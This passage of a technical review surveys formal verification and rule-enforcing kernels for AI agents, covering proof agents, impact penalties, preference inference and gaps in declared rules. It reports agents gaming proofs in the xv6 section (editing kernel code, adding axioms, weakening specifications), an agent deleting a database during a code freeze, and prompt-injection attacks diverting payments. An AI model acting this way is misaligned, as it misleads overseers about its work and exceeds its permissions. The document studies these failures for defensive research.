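Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved a related result about access control in 1976. They modelled a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, for example when the owner of a file lets a colleague read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that lacks it. No algorithm can answer this for every set of commands, because some sets can make the table imitate a Turing machine. The question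 becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change.

Before the analysis begins, someone has to choose which right to examine and which users to trust. The owner of a file can always give others access to it, so an analysis that includes the owner will nearly always find that the right can spread. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman therefore suggested removing trusted users from the table first.

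Searching for an inductive invariant can take too long even when the system is finite and the question is decidable. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) considers algorithms that learn about a system through queries that check whether every step from one set of states ends in another. For any such algorithm that makes only a polynomial number of queries, the proof constructs two systems that produce the same query results, only one of which has a reasonably short inductive invariant.

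All of these results are about how hard it is to answer a question that someone has already asked. The same is true of Ray's result that no program can always tell whether a gate policy will ever block anything. An imaginary computer with unlimited computing power could decide whether the total spent can exceed 100, but the owner would still have to choose to ask about 100 rather than 50.

The budget example has only 5,151 states, so a laptop can determine almost instantly which of them are reachable. Undecidability is not an obstacle here, but the owner still has to supply the requirement. Any reason why a kernel cannot derive its requirements must also apply to this small system, and Rice's theorem does not.

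### AI agents that write the supporting invariants

Language models are well suited to finding supporting invariants because a wrong guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. A model can propose an invariant, and a separate program can check whether it meets the three conditions. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for compilers, in which an untrusted program proposes an invariant and a verified procedure checks it.

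Distributed protocols are the rules that let many computers act as one system, and experts often need weeks or months to find inductive invariants for them. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* combines IC3 with language models to find these invariants automatically, and tests the method on 29 protocols. For every protocol it solved, a formal proof confirmed that the invariant holds for a system of any size. Each search began with the safety property the protocol was supposed to have.

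Other researchers have applied agents to GPU kernels, which are small programs that run in thousands of parallel threads on a graphics chip and are unrelated to safety kernels. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to annotate these programs so that a verifier can prove that they access only memory they are allowed to use and that no two threads interfere with each other's data. The agent succeeded for 74% of the programs in one part of a standard benchmark. For 14%, the system also achieved the harder goal of proving that the program computes the same function as a reference version written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

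The verifier fixes the two safety goals in advance, and the PyTorch program defines the third. Chatterjee and colleagues kept language models out of the step that translates the PyTorch program into a formal specification, so that people could trust the goal. An agent can make any program "safe" by assuming conditions that no actual use of it could meet, so they also ran basic checks to catch such assumptions.

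Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, tested newer models on 30 problems from the same benchmark. The system proved all 30 of Claude Opus 5's programs equivalent to the reference, 23 safe, and 22 both. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it proved 18 equivalent, 23 safe, and 11 both. Each model attempted the set only once. The equivalence proofs cover a sequential translation of each program, so they apply to the original only if the translation is accurate.

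One of their cases shows how a supporting invariant helps a verifier. Opus 5 wrote a safe matrix multiplication, but the verifier could not confirm that every read stayed within bounds. In the next round, the model left the computation unchanged and supplied the missing facts by stating the array sizes and repeating them as loop invariants.

Much of this work is routine. In more than fifty runs, the agents proved again the same small fact about filling an output array, with only the reference function changing from one problem to the next.

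The reference also determined what counted as a mistake. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Terra used a standard function that returns the larger of two numbers. The function ignores "not a number", a special value that marks an invalid result, whereas the reference passes it on. The two versions give the same results on all ordinary inputs, but the checker rejected the model's program in all five attempts. If the reference had ignored invalid values, the same line of code would have been correct, and code that passed them on would have been wrong.

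### Restating the goal for xv6

The largest example so far is a proof about xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify the 6,657 lines of code in its kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents wrote most of a proof development of about 1.6 million lines in 102 days, and the work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

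Kaashoek and Zeldovich remained closely involved, typing 6,058 prompts containing about 160,000 words. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many just told an agent to finish a particular proof. The long ones mostly dealt with design, such as which abstraction to use. They found that agents were good at proofs once the specification and invariants were clear, but poor at introducing abstractions and at working out which part of the system should control shared data.

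When the goal for the file system was imprecise, agents came up with invariants that bounded certain counts, such as the number of directory entries that refer to a file. These invariants were enough to prove that the kernel was safe, in the sense that it would not fail on an inconsistent count, but they did not connect the bytes on the disk to the files and directories that those bytes represent.

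This was partly an engineering problem, since the proofs became unmanageable when every operation had to account for individual bytes. But the agents had also met a weaker goal than the researchers intended. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then required invariants that relate disk blocks to files and directories. It took three attempts to reach a workable design for keeping the file system consistent after a crash. They write that in failures like this one, they had not fully understood the problem they were giving the agents.

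A theorem about crashes had a more basic fault. It was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so the proof, though valid, did not show whether files survive. An agent had recorded this problem in a long project document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when an agent they had asked to archive the finished projects replied that this one was unfinished.

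The proof checker could not have caught the problem, because it only verifies that a proof establishes the theorem as written. The statement of the final theorem, which covers what appears on the user's screen, depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions plus a model of the processor. Agents wrote many of these definitions, but people have to check that they mean what they should. The theorem restricts what the system may print, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond.

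Agents sometimes changed the problem instead of solving it. One agent could not prove a claim about creating files, so it altered the operating system's code. On another attempt, an agent added the claim as an axiom, which an automatic report on the proof's assumptions exposed. The claim was unprovable because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier. The researchers responded by keeping each specification in a separate file from its proof, so that agents knew which files they were expected to leave alone.

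One of the bugs violated none of the kernel's internal safety invariants. The command kill(0) marked an unused slot in the process table as killed, so a later program would die as soon as it started. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the problem while specifying what each system call should do, because an accurate description of kill(0) was so strange. The agents could have proved that the code matched that description, but the researchers decided that kill(0) should do nothing and changed the code.

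## The argument that a kernel cannot derive its own requirements

The xv6 code did not determine what kill(0) should do, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to decide. People also chose the requirements in the earlier examples, but examples cannot prove that a more capable kernel would be unable to derive its own. The argument below is more general, and it does not depend on computing power, so it applies even to the budget with 5,151 states. It is a reconstruction, not a published theorem, although parts of it closely resemble existing AI safety research.

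### Two firms with identical records

Imagine that Ana and Ben each own a small firm and use the same email-and-payments assistant, with the same tools and effect declarations. Their records also happen to match. Over six months, each assistant has made 40 payments to the same eight suppliers, for the same amounts on the same days. On Monday, both assistants propose transfer(Marlow Plumbing, 300). Neither firm has paid this plumber before.

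Ana allows payments to new recipients because she would rather lose $300 now and then than wait for repairs. Ben forbids them until he has phoned the recipient, because a fake invoice once cost him a lot of money. Neither owner has recorded this anywhere the kernel can read. Allowing a payment to a new recipient would therefore break Ben's rule, while blocking it would refuse a legitimate payment at Ana's firm. The kernel cannot infer the owners' rules from the logs either, because at both firms every logged payment went to one of eight known suppliers, though only Ben wants that to continue.

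The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A kernel that derives its own rules has only these inputs: the state, the proposed call, the effect declarations and the history of earlier calls.
2. Two deployments can agree on all of these inputs and still differ in which calls are acceptable.
3. A program that receives the same inputs returns the same rules.
4. The kernel therefore adopts the same rules in both deployments, and in at least one of them the rules are wrong.

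Premise 3 is the easiest to defend. A kernel that learns changes its rules only in response to its history, which is already on the list of inputs. A kernel could also choose its rules at random. Suppose it bans new recipients with probability p. It is wrong at Ana's firm with probability p and wrong at Ben's with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so choosing at random can't reduce the chance of error at one firm without raising it by the same amount at the other.

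The conclusion applies to only one rule, and the kernel might get every other rule right at both firms. The argument also doesn't show how often owners disagree. If 95% of them forbade new recipients, a kernel with a built-in ban would suit most firms. But that ban would be a norm (a standard for what is acceptable) that the kernel's developer had chosen for every owner, not one the kernel had derived from the state or the logs.

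### Rules that are safe under every set of norms

A kernel that blocks every call some owner could object to must block everything, because for any call there is a possible set of norms that forbids it. An owner whose calendar contains medical appointments, for example, could forbid even looking up an entry. Such a kernel would be safe at Ben's firm, but it would also block every call at Ana's, so a developer cannot avoid the choice this way.

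Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, similarly argues that a robot cannot do anything at all if it avoids every action that could do large, irreversible harm according to at least one possible utility function. A utility function scores each outcome by how good it is.

Blocking everything may not be acceptable either. If an owner requires the assistant to pay wages by Friday, a kernel that blocks the payment causes the failure the owner wanted to prevent. The developer can avoid this by considering only reasonable norms, but then someone has to decide which norms are reasonable.

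### Giving the kernel more to read

The first premise describes existing kernels fairly well. ClampAI's kernel reads the declared action and the state, and ignores the agent's explanation of its reasoning. Its rules must be pure functions of the state, with no randomness and no calls to outside services. These limits help with security. Instructions that an attacker plants in the agent's explanation can reach the audit log, but the kernel never evaluates them.

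A developer could build a kernel that reads more, such as a firm's staff handbook. Suppose Ben's handbook says "Phone every new supplier before the first payment". The two firms' inputs now differ, so the kernel can allow the plumber's payment at Ana's firm and block it at Ben's. The argument doesn't apply to this kernel, because the argument's first premise is false here.

But Ben put the rule about new suppliers in the handbook; the kernel did not derive it from facts about payments. Someone also had to configure the kernel to treat the handbook as authoritative, because the firm's files include other documents that contain instructions. A supplier's terms of business, for example, might require customers to pay every invoice within seven days. If the kernel took its rules from any document that looked like a policy, a fraudster could add a rule by sending the firm a fake policy.

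The same reasoning applies to a kernel that uses a language model trained on human writing. The model may contain the information that many firms check new suppliers, but that information came from people, and the model still has no information about whether Ben or Ana wants the check. Richer inputs can therefore solve the kernel's problem, but only by bringing in norms from outside the kernel.

### Defaults that look universal

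The second premise matters less if a few rules suit nearly everyone. "Avoid irreversible changes" and "keep your impact low" look like rules that a designer could assume both Ana and Ben would accept. Researchers have tried to express these rules mathematically for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. Ideally, a general penalty for impact would protect the vase without the designer having to name it.

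In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the agent receives its task reward minus β times a penalty d, where β is a weight that the designer sets. One formula covers two of the best-known penalties:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here s is the state after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline state. Vₓ(s) measures how well the agent could achieve x starting from s. The weights wₓ set how much each x counts, and f sets how to count the differences between Vₓ(s) and Vₓ(s′).

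For relative reachability, x ranges over all possible states, Vₓ measures how easily the agent could reach state x, and f counts losses and ignores gains. Suppose a room has ten arrangements, all reachable from the baseline state. Pushing a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, leaves only four reachable, so the penalty is the average loss, 6/10 = 0.6. Pushing the box to the side leaves nine reachable, so the penalty is 0.1. An agent that could reach its goal either way would therefore push the box to the side.

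For attainable utility preservation, x ranges over other reward functions the agent might have had, and Vₓ is the most reward it could obtain under each. Here f counts gains as well as losses. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains that a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding to avoid being switched off, because hiding makes it better able to pursue most goals.

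Turner and colleagues also provide the best evidence against the second premise. They tested agents in small grid worlds, where the side effects to avoid included trapping a crate in a corner and bumping into a person. They generated the other reward functions at random, so these contained no information about what people value. The agents still tended to complete their tasks cautiously, even with as few as five random reward functions. This is probably because many goals depend on the same things, as when a broken machine sets back almost anyone who might have used it.

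A kernel could apply the same idea by calculating d for each proposed call and blocking calls above a threshold. This might prevent some serious damage at both firms without either owner having to describe it. But d is the same for the plumber's payment at both firms, since their states and tools are the same, even though only Ben objects to the payment.

### Choosing a baseline and a weight

The designer also has to choose the baseline s′, and each of the usual choices can lead to bad behaviour. The first two examples in this table come from Krakovna and colleagues. The third comes from later work by Krakovna and others, as described in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021).

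| Baseline | Comparison state | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

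In the third case, the agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, because the penalty already counts the vase that the wind will break. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce it. The inaction baseline would encourage the agent to close the door, but also to undo its rescue of the vase on the belt. Lindner and colleagues explained the difference by what the designer wants. The purpose of the task is to keep the vase on the belt intact, while opening the door is only a means to an end. They concluded that choosing a baseline that handles both cases was still an unsolved problem.

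Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety for some tasks. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. An expert could instead design a safe baseline policy, but the expert would need to know what counts as safe.

The weight β determines how much disruption the agent will accept for a given reward. Krakovna and colleagues compare two irreversible actions: a robot breaking a vase to save a few seconds and one breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty is larger than the small gain from saving time but smaller than the large reward for the omelette. In the room with the box, suppose the task earns a reward of 1 and the only route requires pushing the box into the corner. With β = 1, the agent gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and goes ahead. With β = 2, it would lose 0.2, so it stays where it is.

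Turner and colleagues call their weight λ and describe it, loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. In their grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its goal. Ending the episode reduced to zero its ability to pursue every other goal, so the scaled penalty was λ and the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative. In the crate world, small values of λ allowed side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high value and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but somebody has to judge when the agent is useful enough.

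*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that controls the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by adjusting λ while the system runs, so λ doesn't have to be set by hand. The method still needs a definition of an undesirable outcome and a tolerable rate.

A kernel faces a harder version of this problem because it usually has no measure of how valuable a task is. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strict ban on making the starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. Similarly, a kernel that blocked every irreversible call would block all final bank transfers, including those to the eight suppliers that Ana and Ben have paid for months. A more lenient kernel would need a threshold, which the owner would again have to choose.

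### Armstrong's bucket of water

Even irreversibility depends on what people care about. In Armstrong's example, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different mix of salts from the pool water. If people want only a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring that balance will take a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, no one can restore it.

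Turner replied in the comments that attainable utility preservation is not meant to infer what people mean by low impact. Kicking the bucket would affect the agent's ability to pursue most goals, so the agent would walk around it, and Turner saw no real risk in that. On this view, the method's purpose is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. Armstrong answered that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket. Krakovna gave the example of a fire on the far side of the pool. In that case, the designer would set a low weight on the penalty.

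Another commenter, Michael Cohen, argued that the method could recognise valuable water without any information about human preferences. Spilling water with a particular mix of salts makes any goal that requires the mix harder to achieve, by roughly the cost of making it again. The penalty should therefore be higher for spilling an expensive mix than a cheap one, although Cohen was unsure whether this would happen in practice. This is a good answer for the industrial water, which is useful for many purposes, but it does not protect the bath water, which matters to one person for reasons that few other goals would reflect.

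Krakovna and Armstrong ended up with similar views. Krakovna wrote that an impact measure can use some information about human values, provided that it needs less of it than a system that tries to learn those values in general. Armstrong agreed, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values.

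Impact measures may therefore reduce the number of rules an owner has to supply. For example, Ana and Ben could share a default against wiping the firm's files. They would still each have to decide for themselves how to handle new recipients, because that depends on how each weighs delay against fraud.

### Asking before changing anything

An agent can also ask for the norms it lacks. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that divides the features of its world into free features, which it knows it may change, locked features, which it knows it must leave alone, and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user gives permission. The hard part is choosing which questions to ask, because a user would soon tire of answering one about every door and carpet.

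In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. To work out which features could matter, the robot first finds the best route for different combinations of permissions and notes what each route changes. One door and one box do not appear in any of these routes, so the robot never has to ask about them.

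It then chooses the questions with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking better ones. Suppose it can ask only one question, and take these invented times: a detour that changes nothing takes 20 minutes, the route through the door takes 14 and the route over the carpet takes 5.

- If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. It takes the 20-minute detour when asking about the door would have led to the 14-minute route, so its regret is 6 minutes.
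- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free. It takes 20 minutes instead of 5, so its regret is 15 minutes.

The robot therefore asks about the carpet. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the best set of questions of a given size. They also ran 1,500 simulated trials, each with ten carpets placed at random on a six-by-six grid. Their algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever they could compare the two, and took less time than the exhaustive search as the number of questions grew. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same three researchers tried to minimise the number of side effects an agent has to ask about before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

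These results show that a program can decide which norms it needs to know, but it still cannot supply the answers. The simulations also left out much of the difficulty of questioning real users, who may misunderstand a question or change their minds. The robot started with a complete model of its world, a list of features and a goal. The goal implied that the robot was free to change its own position and the switch, and without any free features it could not have moved.

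In Ana's and Ben's firms, the assistant could treat the set of people it has paid as an unknown feature and ask whether it may add the plumber. Ana would say yes and Ben would say no. ClampAI has a simple rule template for this, which blocks all actions until an approval flag is set. Once the owners have answered, the two kernels have different inputs and can make different decisions. Each owner supplies the missing norm by answering one question, which is much less work than writing a policy.

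### From "is" to "ought"

The argument about the two firms resembles the philosopher David Hume's complaint, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. The kernel's inputs are all statements about what is, such as "the firm has paid eight suppliers", but the rule "do not pay anyone else" is a statement about what ought to be.

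However, the kernel argument holds even if Hume is wrong and moral truths do follow from facts about the world. Ana and Ben could still want different things for their firms. What Ben wants is a fact about Ben, but the kernel's inputs do not include it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the kernel could not work out what Ben wanted from his behaviour alone, even if it recorded everything he did. They describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem.

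Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can produce π whatever R is.

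Suppose Ben always refuses to pay new recipients. Applied to Ben, their analysis allows all of these explanations:

| What Ben wants | How Ben chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid paying new recipients | He acts sensibly on his wishes |
| Nothing | He refuses new recipients regardless of what he wants |
| To do exactly what he does in each situation | He takes whatever action satisfies him most at that moment |
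| To pay new recipients | He does what a sensible person with the opposite wishes would do |

More observation cannot distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Whatever the observer does on Ben's behalf, under some reward function that fits the evidence, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The second and third explanations in the table need little more than a description of Ben's behaviour. Any explanation has to generate that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these two. The fourth explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one for the planner and one for the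 reward, so it is about as simple as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would endorse is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number tends to affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

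One objection is that people infer each other's wishes all the time. Anyone who watched Ben phone a new supplier before paying would guess that he was worried about fraud. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think a few of them might be enough to infer the rest from data.

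Methods that infer what people want can recover a great deal if their assumptions about people are right, but those assumptions do not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 2019 conference submission whose method learns the planner as well as the reward. It first assumes that people are roughly rational but make random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that learns what people care about from the state of their surroundings, assuming that they have already arranged things to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it.

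### Norms from outside the kernel

The argument therefore shows that norms must come from outside the kernel's basic inputs. The source might be a handbook, an answer to a question, a developer's default or an assumption about how behaviour reflects wishes. But a person may not have to write each rule. Zhang and colleagues' robot needs permission only for the features that affect its route, and one answer from Ben about new recipients could cover thousands of later payments.

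A program can also turn one source of norms into many rules. Sterling, for example, derived nine invariants from one ontology of how security flaws become public. One forbids publishing a flaw before a fix is available, unless the flaw is already public or an agreed deadline has passed. A person put that policy in the ontology but did not have to write the predicate that enforces it.

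## What declared rules leave uncovered

Sterling's nine invariants came from one ontology, so they can forbid only what its author thought to include. Every set of declared rules has this limitation, so an owner will want to know how much harm the rules leave unblocked.

Coverage is the share of harmful behaviour that at least one declared rule would block. If H is the set of all harmful things an agent could do and B is the set of things the rules block, then

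coverage = |H ∩ B| / |H|.

A developer can check whether an action is in B by submitting it to the kernel, but nobody has a complete list of H. Suppose the owner of the email-and-payments assistant writes down ten harms and the rules block eight of them, or 80%. If someone then discovers an eleventh harm that no rule blocks, the figure drops to 73%, although neither the kernel nor the agent has changed. H also differs between owners. The $300 payment to a new plumber is in H at Ben's firm but not at Ana's.

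Even with a complete list of harms, coverage would be hard to measure. Suppose the only possible harm is a payment to a fraudster of any whole number of dollars from 1 to 5,000. The daily cap of $1,000 blocks 4,000 of these 5,000 payments, or 80%, but a fraudster who knows about the cap will ask for $1,000, which the cap allows. A useful figure would have to weight each harm by its likelihood and severity, and attackers can change the likelihoods.

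### Past incidents as a substitute for the full list

A list of past incidents is the nearest available substitute for H. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 publicly reported safety incidents involving language models and AI agents, from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged whether each could have been prevented by a "harness", meaning all the software around a model that controls its contact with the world. They classed 40 incidents as fully preventable, 11 as partly preventable and one as mainly a problem with the model's own goals.

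If Ng and colleagues judged correctly, rules written beforehand would have fully prevented at most 40 of the 52 incidents, or 77%. The harness also includes sandboxes, input filters, output filters and monitors, so some of the 40 may not have been preventable by declared rules alone. Ng and colleagues also made their judgments after the incidents, when it was clear what a rule would have needed to forbid. The published totals do not show how far below 40 the real number is.

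How much foresight a preventive rule would have required seems to vary a good deal with the type of incident. One coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. People had already decided on the freeze, so a rule against destructive commands during it would have required no foresight about AI. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. To prevent that with a rule, someone would have had to anticipate the problem and then find a way to compare each of the chatbot's statements with the airline's real policies.

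A fairer test would be to give people a description of each system as it was beforehand, ask them to write rules for it, and check whether those rules would have blocked the incident. Even this test would cover only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

### Four gaps

Harm can get past a working kernel in at least four ways, and each needs a different repair.

The simplest gap is a missing rule. Suppose a stranger emails the assistant a fake invoice for $900, and the assistant pays it. The payment is under the daily cap, contains no personal data and happens while access is still in force, so all three of the owner's rules permit it. The state already includes a list of approved recipients, but the owner's rules apply it only to emails. One more line of code would apply it to payments too.

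*NOMOS* (2026) is a system that turns written policies into gates on tool calls. In tests, an agent under attack emailed its user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The gate allowed the email because the written policy did not forbid it.

Sometimes the owner cannot write a rule because the kernel's state lacks a fact the rule needs. Suppose the assistant pays a regular supplier for goods that never arrived. The state has no record of deliveries, so no predicate can test whether the goods came. The developer has to add a variable for deliveries, and someone at the firm has to keep it up to date.

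Third, a tool may do something other than what its effect declaration describes. In an example from ClampAI's documentation, an action declares one deleted file, but its code deletes 100. The kernel adds one to its count, so the action still passes a rule that allows up to ten deletions. The email-and-payments assistant could have the same problem if it sent a payslip to an approved address that turned out to be a mailing list with sixty members, because the kernel would record one message to one approved recipient.

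Ambar marks ClampAI's guarantee about rules "not applicable" for a web request or shell command with no declared effects, and only the budget limit still holds. The package includes a component intended to compare the kernel's record with the real environment at intervals and stop the agent if they differ. This check could reveal the mismatch only after the payslip had gone out.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, studied how to detect such mismatches before an agent uses a tool. They took eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones whose descriptions gave no sign of the hidden behaviour. A set of logical rules then decided which tools to reject, using progressively more evidence:

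| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Plus effects observed in trial runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions alone were useless for telling the two groups apart. Trial runs helped, but they show only what a tool does on the inputs tested. Source code can show behaviour that no trial triggered, but it also made two legitimate tools look dangerous because they could run other programs or capture the screen.

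The remaining gap is calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. If the firm's day begins at midnight, the assistant can pay a fraudster $1,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12:10 a.m. without breaking the cap. Ravindran and Deochake describe a workflow that reads records from a database and then updates a project page on an outside service. Each tool is acceptable alone, but using both can move private records out of the firm.

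Their system blocks this workflow because it has rules about combinations of calls. When they removed such rules from a version written in ordinary code, that version still handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. Somebody has to think of the dangerous combinations, and with 20 tools there are 400 ordered pairs of calls and 8,000 ordered triples, before considering the arguments.

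A program can search these sequences for ones that achieve a given goal. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine and tests it by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent, then checking whether the policy permits any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is more demanding than trying a few attacks to see whether they work, but it can find only sequences that lead to a goal someone has specified.

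### Perfect test scores

Some recent systems have perfect scores on their own tests. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks an agent's actions against explicit permissions and controls where labelled information may go. In 33 scripted tasks, it performed 119 actions with effects, none of them unauthorised. With only a plain wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 effects were unauthorised, so the tasks did include opportunities for unauthorised actions.

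None of the 119 effects was unauthorised, but they came from tasks designed for the test, so Zhang states that the result describes only the tasks and effects checked and does not estimate the risk from agents in general. If the effects had been a random sample of everything agents do, the true rate of unauthorised effects would probably be below 2.5%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 119 is 0.975¹¹⁹, or about 5%.

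Zhang also removed protections one at a time. Two of 121 effects were unauthorised without the separation between different agents' data, and 1 of 120 was unauthorised without the limit on what a new process inherits from its parent. When Zhang removed one of the approval checks, none of the 118 effects were unauthorised. The full system also had none, so the tasks could not show whether that check prevents unauthorised effects. It may well do so in situations that the 33 tasks do not include.

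A list linking rules to tests does not reveal missing rules either. Zhang's project links 149 declared invariants to a collection of 8,903 tests. The list, which Zhang calls a map of coverage, shows which tests belong to which invariant, but it would not show that a 150th invariant was missing.

Ravindran and Deochake report another perfect result. They implemented their policy as logical rules, as ordinary code and as instructions to a language model, and each version classified all 20 runtime scenarios correctly. But they had designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so they conclude that the result shows that the implementation matches the rules, not how well the rules would cover real use. They also warn that logical rules always give the same answer to the same question, whether or not it is right, so if someone forgot an exception, the system will make the same mistake every time.

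A benchmark's scoring can also miss attacks. With the *NOMOS* gate in place, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded no successful attacks on the banking tasks for either of two agent models. But attackers' instructions did divert payments to people the user had paid before, which the scoring did not count as successful attacks.

### Planting faults to find weak rules

Developers can use mutation testing to find gaps in their tests. A program deliberately introduces small faults into the software, such as raising the payment cap from 1,000 to 10,000, and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, none of them checks that payments between those amounts are blocked, although the rule itself may be fine.

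*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires that, before a new feature is released, each invariant come with deliberately broken models that the checker must reject. In one of these models, an action can take effect without the required permission token, and the checker finds a four-step sequence that exposes the fault. The checkers caught all 40 planted faults, which is good evidence that they do not simply approve everything, but each fault broke an invariant that Soni had already written.

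Soni followed the same system through six further releases. The original safety invariants held throughout, and most releases added new ones. When the system gained a long-term memory, Soni added a rule that forgetting a fact must also delete any records derived from it. Another release added three features and no invariants. Soni counts this as a success, since a method that needed a new guarantee for every feature would soon become impractical. That is reasonable, but the checkers would also have found no violations if the release had needed a rule that nobody thought of. Soni also acknowledges that the models are small, with at most 291 states, and that the project graded its own results.

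A vacuity check looks for rules that pass only because they have nothing to test. For example, "every request receives an answer" is true of a system that never receives requests. In ClampAI's introductory example, the personal-data rule always tests an empty string, so it passes without providing any protection. A developer could detect this by putting a card number in the email and seeing that the rule still passes.

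Chip designers use a related measure that can help reveal missing rules. They write down properties that a chip must have, and a program proves that the design has them. To check whether they have listed enough properties, another program alters the design, perhaps by fixing one signal at zero, and repeats the proof. If every property still holds, none of them depends on that signal at that point. Property coverage is the share of such alterations that break at least one property. Engineers can calculate it because it is based on a list of the design's parts, which they have, rather than a list of all possible harms.

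A developer could adapt this to a kernel by taking legitimate calls, changing one argument at a time and submitting the results. For the email-and-payments assistant, the outcome might look like this:

| Legitimate call | Altered call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier $300 | Pay the same supplier $30,000 | The daily cap blocks it |
| Pay a supplier $300 | Pay a stranger $300 | Allowed |
| Email a payslip to the accountant | Email the payslip to a stranger | The personal-data rule blocks it |
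| Quote a customer $4,000 | Quote the customer $400 | Allowed |

The second row shows that no rule restricts who can receive money, which the owner may never have noticed. But the program would also report that no rule restricts the greeting at the top of an email, which hardly matters. The owner has to go through the allowed calls and decide which ones are harmful. The method also cannot detect the problem with undelivered goods, because neither the calls nor the state contain any delivery information to alter.

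### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

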